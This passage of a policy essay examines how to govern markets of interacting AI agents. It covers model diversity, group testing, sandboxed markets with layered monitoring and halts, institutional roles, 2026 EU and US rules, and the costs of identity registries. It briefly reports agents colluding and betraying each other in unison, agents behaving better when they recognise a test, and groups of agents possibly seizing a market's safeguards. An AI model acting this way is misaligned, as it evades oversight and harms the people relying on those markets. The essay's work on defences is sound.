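A government could require critical services to use more than one base model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare dependence on one model to the widespread use of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a single worm could infect all the computers running it. In a more recent example from Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, and those that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same time.

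Suppose every hospital in a network uses the same model, which has a 1% chance of failing everywhere on a given day. Half the hospitals then switch to a second model that is just as reliable. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between the errors of different model families. If the two models' failures have the same correlation, the chance of a failure at every hospital drops to about 0.27%, but the chance of a failure in at least half of them rises to about 1.7%.

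A diversity rule is useful when the part of a service that still works can take over from the part that has failed, for instance when hospitals can accept each other's patients. It makes things worse if the whole service stops whenever any part does. The rule would also have to apply to base models rather than brands.

### Testing whole groups

A test of a few agents can miss problems that appear only in larger groups. Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game for 12 hours and measured the share of their proposed code changes that ended up in the finished program. The share fell as the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models. Agents running some newer models avoided the problem mostly by working on different files.

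Developers can run such tests with copies of their own models, but they can't see the private instructions that rivals' customers give their agents. A neutral party would have to run a test market open to agents from different companies. Tomašev and colleagues also want testers to keep attacking real markets after release, partly with AI systems designed to find weaknesses in groups of agents. This could catch collusion or sabotage that no single-agent test would find, though agents that recognise a test may behave better than usual.

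### Markets with walls

Tomašev and colleagues combine many of these remedies in a design with four layers:

1. The market's own rules cover things like identity, fees and automatic halts.
2. Each agent has to meet minimum safety standards, such as stopping reliably when told to.
3. People and software monitor the market, investigate incidents and look for groups of agents that are gaining unexpected abilities.
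4. Laws, insurance and international agreements apply from outside.

Agents would trade in a "sandbox", a market without direct access to the open internet, the real financial system or critical infrastructure. A fully closed sandbox would prevent them from affecting the outside world, while a partly closed one would let them affect it only through monitored gateways. For example, pharmacies' agents could bargain with suppliers' agents inside a partly closed sandbox, but software would check each order before it left, and a person would have to approve any unusual order.

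A fully closed market is the safest, but it could not deliver medicine or anything else to people outside it. Every gateway that makes the market more useful could also let harm spread beyond it. Having people approve the orders that leave the market may not scale. If a million orders left each day and 1% needed three minutes of human review, the work would take more than 60 full-time staff. NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without thinking.

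The layers back each other up only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently stops 90% of harmful actions, one in 10,000 gets through. But if 1% of harmful actions exploit a weakness that all four share, about one in 100 gets through.

Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge more, but admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. They describe many of their measures as undeveloped and suggest starting with narrow, controllable markets. That seems sensible, because people could test fees and halts in a small market before relying on them.

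### Defined roles and mutual checks

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think training by human feedback won't work for billions of agents because it is too much like a parent correcting a child. They propose "institutional alignment", which would add rules about what each agent's job allows it to do. A courtroom works because the judge, attorneys and jury have defined roles, no matter who fills them. In a company, one agent might order goods, another confirm delivery and a third pay, so no agent could steal money through a fake supplier without the others' help.

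Evans and colleagues also propose that AI systems in different institutions check one another. A labour department's AI might test a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check a system used by the government. Otherwise, they argue, financial regulators would have to use spreadsheets to catch trading systems that collude in ways people can't follow.

The essay doesn't test any such institution, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In a game-building experiment, Anthropic told some groups of agents which teams to form and gave others a chief executive. Neither made much difference, but the experiment measured how well the agents worked together, not whether they were safe. Ma and colleagues had much better results when they changed which permissions agents passed to each other. Giving an agent a job title may achieve little unless its role also limits what it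 can do.

Mutual checks have limits too, because a court's AI is a poor check on a government's AI if both have the same blind spots. Evans and colleagues say an agent's identity matters less than how well it fills its role, but if a judge takes a bribe, someone needs to know which judge did it. Their institutions would therefore still need the identity systems that Chan, Wei and colleagues propose.

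### What existed in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act already has some binding rules that can apply to agents. Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and for regulators' enforcement powers. Stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who can get credit, will apply later. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into other products. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU officially published the amended law on 24 July 2026.

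EU countries also had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules in a new directive on product liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, but not for lost money. The directive therefore wouldn't help someone whose shopping agent paid a fraudster. *Agents IA* also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. The EU had withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for one.

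The White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubted that American law covered agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in the law, especially in the liability of model developers. After the Hugging Face incident, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed security standards for agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

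American and allied cyber agencies recommend giving AI agents only the access they need, introducing them in stages and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*. In a separate paper, British regulators call for records that auditors can check and for human involvement that goes beyond routine approval, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026).

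Technical standards were at an early stage. NIST started a programme on agent standards in early 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, still left basic questions open, such as whether an agent's identity details should be permanent or last only for one task. NIST published design principles in October (Booth, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, 2026), but the centre's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the work as open for comments. In August, an American intelligence official said that the government had no unified way to identify agents across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs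 for AI Agents*, 2026).

Companies weren't waiting for the standards. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that controls what an agent may access while it runs, with optional monitoring in the hardware. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports a proposal to link agents that make payments to a verified company identity. Both deal with who an agent works for and what it may do, which are easier to check than how a group of agents will behave.

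### What the rules would cost

A system that ties every agent to a person could also record what that person buys, reads and asks about. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked records would help attackers find valuable targets. In late 2026, internet engineers were still debating how to identify agents, and Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents would mean for the people behind them. An intermediary that kept everyone's names secret would reduce the exposure, but storing all the names in one place would make it an attractive target for thieves.

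Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small firms. If certification costs $50,000, a seller with a million customers pays five cents per customer, while one with a thousand pays $50. Small organisations already find privacy rules time-consuming and want clearer guidance, according to the DRCF, a forum of British regulators. If compliance costs drove small suppliers out of business, the market would depend even more on a few base models, and correlated failures would become more dangerous.

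Whoever runs a registry also gains power. A company could use it to exclude a competitor's agents, and a government could use it against a newspaper or a trade union. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people, or even a group of agents, could take control of the market's central systems and use its safeguards to attack others.

National rules are hard to enforce abroad. A regulator in one country can't inspect an open-weight model running in another. Banks and marketplaces in the regulator's country could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would help stop dishonest traders but not attackers who have no interest in trading. Common international standards would help, but each country has a reason to let its own companies move faster.

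### Resilience instead of central control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control should usually be as close as possible to where AI is used. They call their approach resilience, which means preparing so that accidents and attacks do less damage. Their suggestions include early-warning systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and support for a free press and fair labour markets. They also want several regulators, ideally competing with one another, instead of a single one.

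They also doubt that licences or bans on open-weight models could keep powerful AI in a few hands. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. If everyone had to rely on a few approved models, a leak or flaw in one would also affect far more people.

Suppose 100 hospitals share one central defence that fails on 1% of days. That averages one hospital failure per day, but all 100 fail on the same day. If each hospital had its own defence that failed independently on 5% of days, five would fail on an average day, but almost never more than a dozen. Local defences can be worse on average and still be preferable if the hospitals can cope with a few failures at once but not with a hundred.

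Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models and competing regulators could make a superintelligence harder to control. This objection is weaker if AI progress stalls, so their case for both is strongest in a world without an intelligence explosion. If progress resumed, the objection would apply again, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

Some remedies still need to be centralized. The phone company's five agents need one ledger, and a market needs someone who can halt trading. But each exchange, port or payment network could run its own system, so no global authority is needed. Competition among regulators is riskier, since companies might choose the most lenient one.

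### What a stall would make easier

A stall in AI progress would help most with remedies that depend on experience, such as insurance. An insurer covering 1,000 agents, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a serious loss, would receive about one claim a year. If companies replaced the underlying model every six months, the insurer would have only about half a claim per model to set prices from. After ten years with the same model, it would have about ten claims, enough to estimate the risk to within roughly a third.

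Certificates and reputations would stay meaningful for longer too, because the agent that earned them wouldn't change every few months. Legislators would have a better chance of writing rules for the systems people actually use. For example, when the EU's high-risk rules take effect in 2027 and 2028, AI would be much the same as in 2026. Requiring more than one base model would also be easier, since more companies would offer equally good ones.

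But open-weight copies would keep spreading, and some of their owners would avoid any registry. Halts would also become more disruptive, because a hospital that could switch off its agents for a day in the first year of a stall might not have enough trained staff to do so in the tenth.
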